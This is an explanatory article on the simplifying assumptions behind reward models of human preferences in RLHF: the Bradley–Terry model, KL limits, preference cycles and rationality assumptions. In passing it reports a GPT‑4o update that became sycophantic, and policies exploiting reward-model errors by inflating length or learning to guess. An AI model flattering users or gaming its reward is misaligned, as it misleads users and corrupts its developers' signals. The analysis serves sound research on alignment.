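# Which simplifications in reward and value models of human preferences are safe to deploy

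## How human choices become a reward score, and what is simplified on the way

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives back one number, the reward, as an estimate of how well people would judge the response. Developers of chatbots fit reward models to records of people choosing between responses, and then use the number to train a chatbot or to pick the best of its answers. The usual name for this way of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reward models are the commonest kind of value model, a looser name for any model of what people value. (The "value function" of reinforcement learning is something else: it predicts future reward.)

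Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that developers turn to people's preferences when a task has no right answer, such as judging which of two poems is better, and that people can reliably judge between two answers long before they could write the better one. But people's wants are many-sided, change over time, and differ from person to person, so reducing them to one number takes a series of simplifications. Some of these do almost no harm, while others have contributed to real failures. Whether a simplification is harmful often depends on what the developer does with the number.

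### From a comparison to a score

A developer first pays or asks people, called annotators, to read a prompt and two responses and mark the better response. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, while the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena allowed them. According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards the gradations and keeps only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

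To turn pairs into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose someone asks for help with a letter of complaint, and the reward model gives a polite draft 2.0 and a blunt draft 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the polite draft should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50, a gap of 2 gives 88 and a gap of 3 gives 95. (Whether real choices follow this curve is a separate matter.)

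The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a developer who blocks every response that scores below zero is relying on a zero point that the comparisons never fixed. The formula also doesn't show why the blunt draft got 27 votes. Each annotator may waver, picking the polite draft about three times in four, or 73 people may always want politeness and 27 always want bluntness. Both populations produce the same overall vote and the same scores, though they would want quite different chatbots.

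Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the letter example, an annotator who picks the polite draft adds 0.31 to the sum, and one who picks the blunt draft adds 1.31. The more surprising choice also shifts the scores more. If 73 in 100 annotators pick the polite draft, the opposing shifts cancel out when the gap between the two drafts' scores is about 1.0.

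### From a score to a trained model

The next step is to train the chatbot itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a pre-trained model, trains it to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. In that last stage the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In its standard form the aim is to find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

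average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy in training is π, the policy it started from is π₀, and y is a response that π writes to the prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the responses that π writes, of the logarithm of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. It is zero if nothing has changed. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. (Many papers call this weight β, a letter that others use for how reliably people choose the option they value more.) Some developers set a hard cap on the divergence instead of penalizing it. Both versions are KL limits, and developers use them because annotators only compared responses of the sort that existing models wrote, so the score is a guess for responses far from those.

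This problem has an exact solution, which real training approaches without quite reaching:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

One extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to other responses by e^(1/λ), which is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. An extra point that comes from an error in the reward model has the same effect.

### Other signals in the mix

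A preference score is now usually one reward among several. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. They can also use checkable instructions to build preference pairs. Lambert describes sampling one response to a prompt that includes an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and another to the same prompt without it, then marking the one that follows the instruction as chosen. For tasks that no program can check, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade each response. OpenAI said in 2025 that the factors it weighs in choosing reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them.

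How the signals in a reward are weighted matters as much as which signals are included. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT‑4o model. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

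The checker's score and the preference score are also in different units. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point from the checker, and a wrong but charming answer leads by 2 points on the preference score, meaning that 88 in 100 annotators would pick it. If the developer adds the two scores with equal weights, the wrong answer wins. Comparisons alone can't determine how much charm should count relative to correctness, so the developer has to choose the weights.

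### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

The distinction between abstraction and idealisation is useful for sorting the simplifications in this pipeline. O'Neill (1989) drew it in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* while defending abstract principles of justice against the criticism that they ignore sex, nationality and circumstance. In O'Neill's account, abstraction leaves out features that the reasoning does not depend on, while idealisation makes the reasoning depend on features that the people in question may not have. O'Neill's example of idealisation is the theory of rational choice, whose assumptions about information, coherence and powers of calculation are "actually satisfied by no human agents".

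Reducing an eight-point judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" is an abstraction. It omits how much better the annotator thought the chosen response was, but what it records is still true. Fitting a single score is an idealisation. Its mathematical justification comes from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. Two of these are that the person can compare any two options, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. This claim concerns whether the conditions hold exactly. It doesn't establish how far people depart from them, and a score can still work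 if the departures are small.

O'Neill worried about idealisation that people mistake for abstraction. A theory idealised in this way seems to cover everyone but actually fits those nearest the ideal, so everyone else looks defective. One of O'Neill's cases is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which at one point treats the people who choose the principles of justice as heads of families. This assumes that one member of a family can speak for the others, and it leaves out the question of justice within the family. A reward model can go wrong in much the same way if one pool of annotators speaks for all users, because a minority's considered judgement then looks like a labelling error.

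Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, argues that the distinction between abstraction and idealisation either exists only relative to the modeller's purposes or makes every model in political theory an idealisation. Reward models support the first alternative. Developers commonly leave the annotator's identity out of the data. This omission is an abstraction as long as they use the score only to predict how often this pool of people would choose A. It becomes an idealisation once they use the score to decide what every user gets, because they then falsely assume that it makes no difference who is asking.

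Whether a false assumption is acceptable also depends on the reason for making it. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories, and Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, set out the three kinds. Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable, and is no longer justified when better methods arrive. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference. For example, Boyle's law falsely assumes that gas molecules never collide, but at low pressure the collisions do not change the predictions. The third kind uses several incompatible models at once, as the US National Weather Service does in forecasting. The single reward score looks Galilean, since the training algorithms need one number to maximise. A developer who deploys it to a varied public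 is treating it as minimalist, as though the things it ignores made no difference, and that empirical claim has to be tested.

Nobody has a complete account of human preferences against which to test a reward model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue from cases in physics that an idealisation can be checked without a complete account. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity but kept other false assumptions, and his theory reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly. This justified Bohr's simplification within a known range and showed where it failed. A reward model could be checked in the same way, by adding one piece of real human behaviour at a time, such as annotators contradicting themselves at the rate found in experiments, and seeing whether the scores still rank responses correctly.

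These are the assumptions that most need such a check:

- The chance that a person picks one response over another follows a logistic curve in the difference between two scores on a single scale.
- People choose almost rationally, and their mistakes follow a known pattern.
- Disagreement between annotators is noise.
- One score can serve everyone or, failing that, one score can serve each group.
- Whatever the score leaves out does not matter.
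- If users approve of a response, it has benefited them.
- A higher score still means a better response after hard training to raise it.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimisation methods used in reinforcement learning from human feedback to control engineering, where success has a clear meaning, such as using the least energy. Chatbot developers adopted these methods but have no comparably clear measure of success.

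### What makes a simplification safe

A false assumption can be safe to deploy, but only for a stated use. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defends this way of judging scientific models. For repeated use, a model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given type of situation are very likely to achieve that purpose. This depends on how well the model represents its target, who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. In one of Parker's examples, an idealisation in a computer model amplifies common errors in the starting data, but the model might still be adequate for someone with a better way of estimating that data.

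A simplification in a reward model is safe to deploy if it meets four conditions. First, the order of responses should survive when the simplifying assumption is false to the degree seen in real people, since nearly any assumption will wreck the ranking if it is false enough. Second, there should be a limit on how much worse off training leaves users than they would be under a policy trained on what they really value. Third, that limit should hold for each group of users, because an average can hide harm to a minority. If nine users in ten gain 1 unit of benefit and the tenth loses 5, the average is still a gain of 0.4. Fourth, someone should be able to notice a failure. Before the GPT‑4o update went out, OpenAI's offline tests looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy.

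How demanding these conditions are depends on the use. Ranking candidate responses is the least demanding. The policy writes, say, 16 answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a distortion that preserves the order does no harm. The possible damage is also limited, because picking the best of 16 can make any kind of response at most 16 times as common. If the policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, even the worst possible reward model can raise that only to about 16 in 10,000.

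Reward errors do more damage in training a policy, because the sizes of the gaps between scores now matter and the exponential amplifies them. If the reward model mistakenly gives the same rare bad answer 3 points more than all the others, which it scores alike, then in the exact solution above, with λ at 0.5, the bad answer rises from 1 in 10,000 responses to about 1 in 26. With λ at 0.3, it makes up more than two thirds of all responses. The reward model and its mistake are the same in both cases, but the looser KL limit makes the bad answer the model's usual response. This is Parker's error-amplifying idealisation in another setting, and it means that a good record in ranking is weak evidence that a reward model is fit for training.

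The third use is evaluating models. A developer can compare two chatbots by averaging their reward scores over many prompts, or can skip the reward model and fit Bradley–Terry scores to whole chatbots from people's votes between their answers. Such evaluation is now a business, and Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026. Averaging over more prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. A bias towards long answers, for example, will favour the wordier chatbot however many prompts the developer adds. Evaluation is most misleading when a developer uses the same reward model that trained the chatbot, because training has already pushed the chatbot towards whatever that reward model overrates.

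## Turning choices into scores with a logistic curve

According to the Bradley–Terry formula, 73 annotators in 100 will pick a response whose score is 1.0 higher than its rival's. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what would have to be true of annotators for this to hold exactly. They make three assumptions:

- Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed true utility, r(x, y).
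- Each annotator adds a personal bias b to each response and picks the response with the higher total, without wavering. So the annotator picks A over B when r(x, A) + b(A) is greater than r(x, B) + b(B).
- Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), and this distribution is the same for every prompt and every pair.

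A randomly chosen annotator picks A when b(B) − b(A) is smaller than r(x, A) − r(x, B). The chance that a standard logistic draw is smaller than t is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so setting t to r(x, A) − r(x, B) gives the formula. In the complaint letter example, the polite draft scores 1.0 higher, and the 27 annotators who choose the blunt draft are those whose bias towards it exceeds 1.0.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula in a different way. It treats the quality of each response as a random draw, and obtains Bradley–Terry when every draw comes from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of fixed shape. The fixed shape is restrictive because a response that half the annotators love and half hate gets the same single-peaked spread as one that everybody finds acceptable.

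With only two responses, the formula can fit any split short of unanimity by adjusting the gap between their scores. It makes a testable prediction only when there is a third response. Suppose the polite draft beats the blunt one 73 to 27, and the blunt one beats a rude draft by the same margin. The two gaps add up to 2.0, so the formula predicts that the polite draft will beat the rude one 88 times in 100. If it actually wins 75 times, or 99, no set of scores fits all three results.

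The risky assumption is that the gaps add up along one scale. The exact shape of the curve matters much less. Thurstone's 1927 model assumes that differences are normally distributed, and in this example it predicts 89 wins out of 100 instead of 88. The two curves differ noticeably only in the tails. When two responses are four such steps apart, the worse one wins 18 times in 1,000 under the logistic curve and 7 times under the normal one.

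Ordinary preference data give a developer little chance to check this. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in just one comparison, so the reward model has to infer a response's score from its resemblance to other responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted in this way recovers the true gaps, given enough data and a true utility that varies smoothly with the features of the text. The estimates are least reliable where annotators nearly all agree, because the curve is almost flat there and a small error in the predicted percentage means a large error in the gap.

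### When the right order is enough

A reward model only has to rank responses in the right order to pick the best one. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency, and they argue that it should be the goal of reward modelling, with Bradley–Terry as one way to achieve it. Their argument needs a weaker assumption about annotators than Bradley–Terry does. The chance of choosing the better response must rise from 50% towards 100% as the true gap between the responses grows, but it can follow any rising curve.

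They test this with a cruder method. It splits each comparison into two examples, with one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from each response alone. The classifier's log-odds of "won" serve as the score.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning, and two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the pick with an existing reward model that served as the ground truth. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels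 rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

The stand-in for the truth also supplied the labels. It chose the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where gap is the difference between the two responses' scores and β is choice sharpness, meaning how reliably an annotator picks the option they value more. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rescaled scores, so the simulated annotators followed it exactly. A method that ignores the formula still won, which is good evidence that picking the best response doesn't require it. But the result provides no evidence about real annotators who deviate from the formula, and a best-of-500 test can't be used to detect whether a reward model gets the gaps wrong.

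### When the sizes of the gaps matter

When scores are used to train a policy, the gaps between them matter as well as their order. Suppose a policy starts out giving three responses equally often, and training makes each one's probability proportional to e^score. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the best response gets 67% of the probability. If they are 4, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the best response gets 94%.

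On this one prompt the stretch may look like an improvement, since users get the best response more often, but it causes problems when a policy cannot choose its response so precisely. Suppose that a correct specific answer is worth 2, an honest "I'm not sure" is worth 1 and a wrong specific answer is worth 0, and that the chatbot's guesses are right half the time. Guessing then averages 1, the same as admitting uncertainty. The stretched scores keep the three answers in the same order, but guessing now averages 2, so training will teach the chatbot to guess.

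The classifier's success at picking responses therefore does not carry over to training. Bradley–Terry is easier to justify there because, when its assumptions hold, it recovers the gaps between scores as well as their order. But it infers the size of those gaps from how much annotators disagree. If nearly all of them notice a typo and only half notice a wrong dosage, the typo will lower the score more. The gaps measure how much the differences matter only if people disagree to the same extent about everything, which the third assumption requires.

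### What fitting recovers when the data do not fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of from a story about annotators. They prove that a set of preferences fits Bradley–Terry if and only if there is one positive number h for each response such that, for every pair in the data,

odds that y beats y′ = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

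The score is then the logarithm of h. The same condition can be stated in terms of how a dataset might arise. If, for each prompt, the developer draws the winning response from one distribution and the losing response independently from another, the preferences always fit the logistic curve. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' distribution to its probability under the losers' distribution. Conversely, any preferences that fit the curve can be reproduced by some dataset of this kind.

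This gives developers a way to guarantee a good fit, though a good fit may not mean much. Lambert's recipe for checkable instructions meets the condition by design because it samples one response with the instruction and one without. A dataset in which a strong model writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser would also meet it, but the score would then measure which model probably wrote the response, including any quirks of style that distinguish the two. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that if a developer makes the winning response by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, and Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model for the resulting preferences.

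When the condition fails, fitting still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the true one by this measure, which gives the most weight to the pairs that the developer compared most often.

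More data of the same kind cannot remove all of the error when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry. In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues built one set of preferences that fitted the model and another that did not but had the same nearest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that did not. Part of that 6.6-point error was permanent.

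A reward model's accuracy on new prompts also depends on which pairs it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following prompts, using another reward model to supply the correct labels. Accuracy was 82% with training data from the same source as the test and 78% with data from online forums. Two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75%, although they produced larger score gaps than the forum data. Their comparisons contained little information about the differences that mattered in the test.

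Sun and colleagues suggest having annotators compare responses to different prompts, because two random responses to one prompt are often too similar for annotators to say which is better. This improved their reward models in simulation, but people might have difficulty with comparisons that simulated annotators make easily, such as between a poem and an answer about tax.

### Preferences that go in a circle

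Preferences break the formula most clearly when they form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A-B-C, a third B-C-A, and a third C-A-B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example with three people to argue that the Bradley–Terry assumption would be valid in that case only for data from a single individual.

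If the developer compares all three pairs of responses equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. The reward model then predicts a 50–50 split on pairs where the real split is 67–33. This may do no harm when choosing a response, since each of the three responses is one group's first choice, another group's second and another's last.

But the scores are equal only because each pair was compared equally often. If the developer compares A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit scores A at about 0.29, C at 0 and B at −0.29. If B and C are the pair compared ten times as often, B scores highest. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, so in a cycle even the order of the scores can depend entirely on how often the developer happened to compare each pair. This is a problem for the least demanding use of a reward model as well as for training.

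In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that scores can reproduce every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. They assume that each of at least three annotators draws a ranking at random from a model in which more attractive responses tend to rank higher. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. It also becomes rare for any response to beat every other by a majority.

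The theorem is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds, because it shows only that some cycle will nearly always exist among many responses. It doesn't show that cycles are common or that they involve the best responses. In the simplest case it covers, all rankings are equally likely, and three annotators ranking three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle. Sixteen responses contain 560 sets of three, so about 31 sets will be cycles on average, and it would be surprising to find none. Yet in the population these annotators come from, every pair is split 50–50, which equal scores describe perfectly, so the cycles come from asking only three people.

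### How common cycles are

Ordinary wavering also produces cycles, so a simple count overstates how many are real. A person who flips a coin for each of three comparisons produces a cycle one time in four. A person who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with gaps of 1.0 between neighbouring responses, produces one about 13 times in 100. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes two standards for telling real cycles from noise. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The mixture model requires only that each choice could come from drawing one consistent ranking at random. The three groups above meet the mixture standard but violate weak stochastic transitivity. Both tests depend on choice probabilities, so they need repeated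 judgements of the same pairs.

The tests on people mostly concern things other than chatbot responses. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) examined election ballots, joke ratings and results from a fighting game, and reports that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in pairwise competitions. The researchers converted the ballots and joke ratings from rankings into pairs, so each person's choices were bound to be consistent and cycles could arise only from pooling people. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed people's answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They estimate that describing those answers takes the equivalent of about 2.6 separate rankings. This is evidence against one shared ranking, but several rankings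 can be mixed without creating a cycle.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking each annotator's consistency on sets of three texts that they have already compared in pairs, which avoids asking them the same question twice. It also notes that even a careful annotator might produce a cycle by judging two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. Chatbot responses differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, so annotators can easily switch criteria in this way.

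Noise in annotators' choices would be enough to explain why Bradley–Terry reward models agree with annotators only about 70% of the time. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes this figure and takes it as a possible sign that the Bradley–Terry model cannot capture human preferences. But Sun and colleagues calculate that if utilities are normally distributed and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, annotators would choose the better response about 67% of the time at one plausible noise level and 73% at a slightly lower one. Even a perfect reward model could not agree with them more often than that.

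None of this shows how often people's judgements of chatbot responses form cycles. The usual datasets cannot show it either, because a response that appears in only one comparison cannot be part of an observed cycle.

There is more direct evidence on language models as judges, which matters where developers use them in place of human annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined whether judges of long answers to questions are transitive, and whether they favour an answer for its position or length. Position can distort a count of cycles, because a judge that favours whichever response comes first can produce cycles for reasons unrelated to the responses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) therefore varied the order of the responses when looking for cycles in the judgements of LLaMA3 models.

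Chawla and colleagues ran a stricter test, asking seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 Moral Machine characters, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They repeated each comparison many times, with four wordings and in both orders. If the choices came from a single ranking plus noise, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than noise could explain. One model, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Violations occurred even for city populations, which have a correct order, so inconsistency in a language model's judgements need not reflect a conflict of values.

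On this evidence, developers who use human annotators have only weak reasons to expect many real cycles, but those who use language-model judges should check for them.

### Models that allow cycles, and what they cost

The most direct way to allow cycles is to replace scores with a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses together and returns the probability that one beats the other. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while scoring each response takes 16. The result can also change if the two responses swap places in the input.

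*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs less computation, the General Preference Model. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which define an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds that one response beats another equal the product of the two arrows' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows of length about 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the two-to-one cycle, because each arrow beats the next by those odds. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which one of the two numbers is the same for every response. Sixteen responses still need only 16 evaluations by the language model.

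Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they constructed from an existing dataset by changing which quality decided each comparison. In one cycle, for instance, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices and Bradley–Terry 50% to 63%. This confirms the mathematics, but people did not produce these cycles. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Since RewardBench does not test for cycles, some of that gain may come from the extra numbers.

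The arrows also have trouble with a situation that seems entirely ordinary, in which one response is clearly better than several mediocre ones that form a cycle. If three arrows point 120 degrees apart, no fourth arrow can beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions makes some such cases possible, but that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle. The paper therefore models the log-odds as an ordinary difference in scores plus a cyclic term, so a good response can win on score while the others still form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid improved on both of its components, by 1.23% with the small Gemma-2B model.

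Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a reason to hesitate before adopting any of these. A model that can represent more patterns needs more data to rule out the wrong ones. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n annotations for every pair, and assume that a single score really does lie behind the choices. (For simplicity, they let the choice probability rise in a straight line with the gap.) One estimator treats each pair separately and uses only that pair's n annotations. The other gives each response a score by averaging its results against all K − 1 opponents. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any predicted choice probability is at most

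- √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n ) for separate pairs;
- √( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for pooled scores.

The first limit is larger than the second by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 16 responses, 100 annotations per pair and 95% confidence, the limits are about 21 percentage points for separate pairs and 9 for pooled scores. The developer would need more than five times as many annotations to reduce the first limit to the second.

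These are upper limits on error, and the actual errors could be smaller and closer together. The example also assumes that scores are correct, which favours them. In the two-to-one cycle, pooled scores are wrong by 17 points however much data the developer collects, while the error limit for estimating each pair separately falls below 17 points at about 87 annotations per pair. Real datasets often have one annotation per pair, so the argument for pooled scores is relevant in practice. But it is strongest against a model that learns every pair from scratch. The General Preference Model also pools data, since each response keeps the same few numbers against every opponent, so it should need less extra data than such a model.

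Larger errors matter because training exploits them by favoring responses that a reward model overrates. Formenti and colleagues conclude that general preference models can be more prone to this exploitation. Their experiments address the related question of how to find the errors. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset labeled by a language model, then measured how much the five disagreed. The models' average prediction was wrong on 24% of new comparisons overall, but on 41% of the tenth where they disagreed most.

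Formenti and colleagues then trained two small language models to play a game. The leader writes a response that should leave the five models in agreement, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative that should make them disagree. Training raised the share of response pairs above a fixed high level of disagreement from 10% to 34%, and the share that were both above that level and wrongly judged from 4.4% to 9.6%. The overall error rate fell from 34% to 19%, so the game made errors easier to flag without making them more frequent. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the flagged errors makes a preference model more robust.

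They also did not run the same search against ordinary reward models, so the experiments don't establish which kind is easier to exploit. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained chatbots against both kinds and had GPT-4-turbo compare the chatbots' answers with its own. After three rounds of training, the chatbots trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four settings. But they also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they won less often in all four. In one setting, their win rate was 48% against 44% before the correction and 38% against 42% after it. We would expect this if the General Preference Model overrated length and the chatbots learned to write longer answers, although the judge was a language model and the pattern could have other causes.

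## Assuming that people choose almost rationally

The logistic curve covers a choice between two responses. Researchers who infer what people want from other kinds of choice use a more general formula, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(option c) is proportional to e^(β · r(c))

Here r(c) is the value of option c to the person, and β is how strongly they favor higher-value options. If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, a person with a β of 1 picks the best one 67% of the time. With β at 0 that falls to a third, and with β at 5 it rises to 99%. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which β is absorbed into the scores. When one action leads to another, as on a route through a town, r(c) becomes the total reward the person can expect after taking the action.

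The formula assumes that people make mistakes more often when less is at stake, and that their mistakes are otherwise random. It leaves out consistent biases, such as being too impatient or being impressed by a confident tone. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly to choose with exactly these probabilities, so the formula doesn't describe people with limited time and knowledge.

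Most research on how much this assumption matters is about demonstrations rather than comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes what someone does, such as how they drive, and infers what reward they are pursuing. Only some of the findings apply to chatbots.

### Why developers have to assume something about errors

Learning people's errors from the data, along with their preferences, would be better than assuming them, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

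A person who carries an umbrella on rainy mornings most obviously wants to stay dry, but the behaviour fits other explanations equally well. The person could want nothing and carry the umbrella out of habit, be perfectly rational and want only to carry an umbrella on rainy mornings, or be perfectly irrational and want only not to carry one. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of what the person will do.

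The usual way to break such a tie is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three odd explanations are very simple by this measure, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's real wishes and their exact opposite are about equally simple. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture with qualitative support, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposites for any reasonable programming language.

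Comparisons of text have the same ambiguity. If 73 of 100 annotators pick a polite letter over a blunt one, the polite letter may be worth 1 point more to people with a β of 1, or 1 point less to people with a β of −1. Developers exclude the second reading by assuming that β is positive, which means that people choose the option they value more over half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because no amount of observation can establish it. The assumption is uncontroversial for letters of complaint, but much less so for questions on which most people make the same mistake.

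### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

Any method that infers reward from behaviour must assume something about how people choose. That assumption will be partly false, so we need to know how much error is tolerable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an algorithm with unlimited data that assumes one rule linking reward to behaviour while the person follows another. The algorithm returns a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumed rule were true. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it meets the stricter requirement of ranking all policies in the same order.

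- An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right best policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action sometimes. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern.
- It gets the whole order right only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, but its value for β can be wrong.
- An algorithm that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance for any departure.
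- A wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts when it comes later) or a wrong model of the environment removes even the guarantee about best policies.

A wrong β is harmless by these standards because it only multiplies every score by the same positive number, but it can still do harm in training with a KL penalty. If the annotators' true β is twice what the developer assumes, every fitted gap between scores comes out twice as large as it should, which has the same effect as halving λ. In the earlier example of a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates, with λ at 0.5, doubling the answer's mistaken lead would raise its share from about 4% of responses to 94%. A developer who sets λ by looking at the results corrects for this without having to know β, but one who copies λ from a project with different annotators leaves the error in place.

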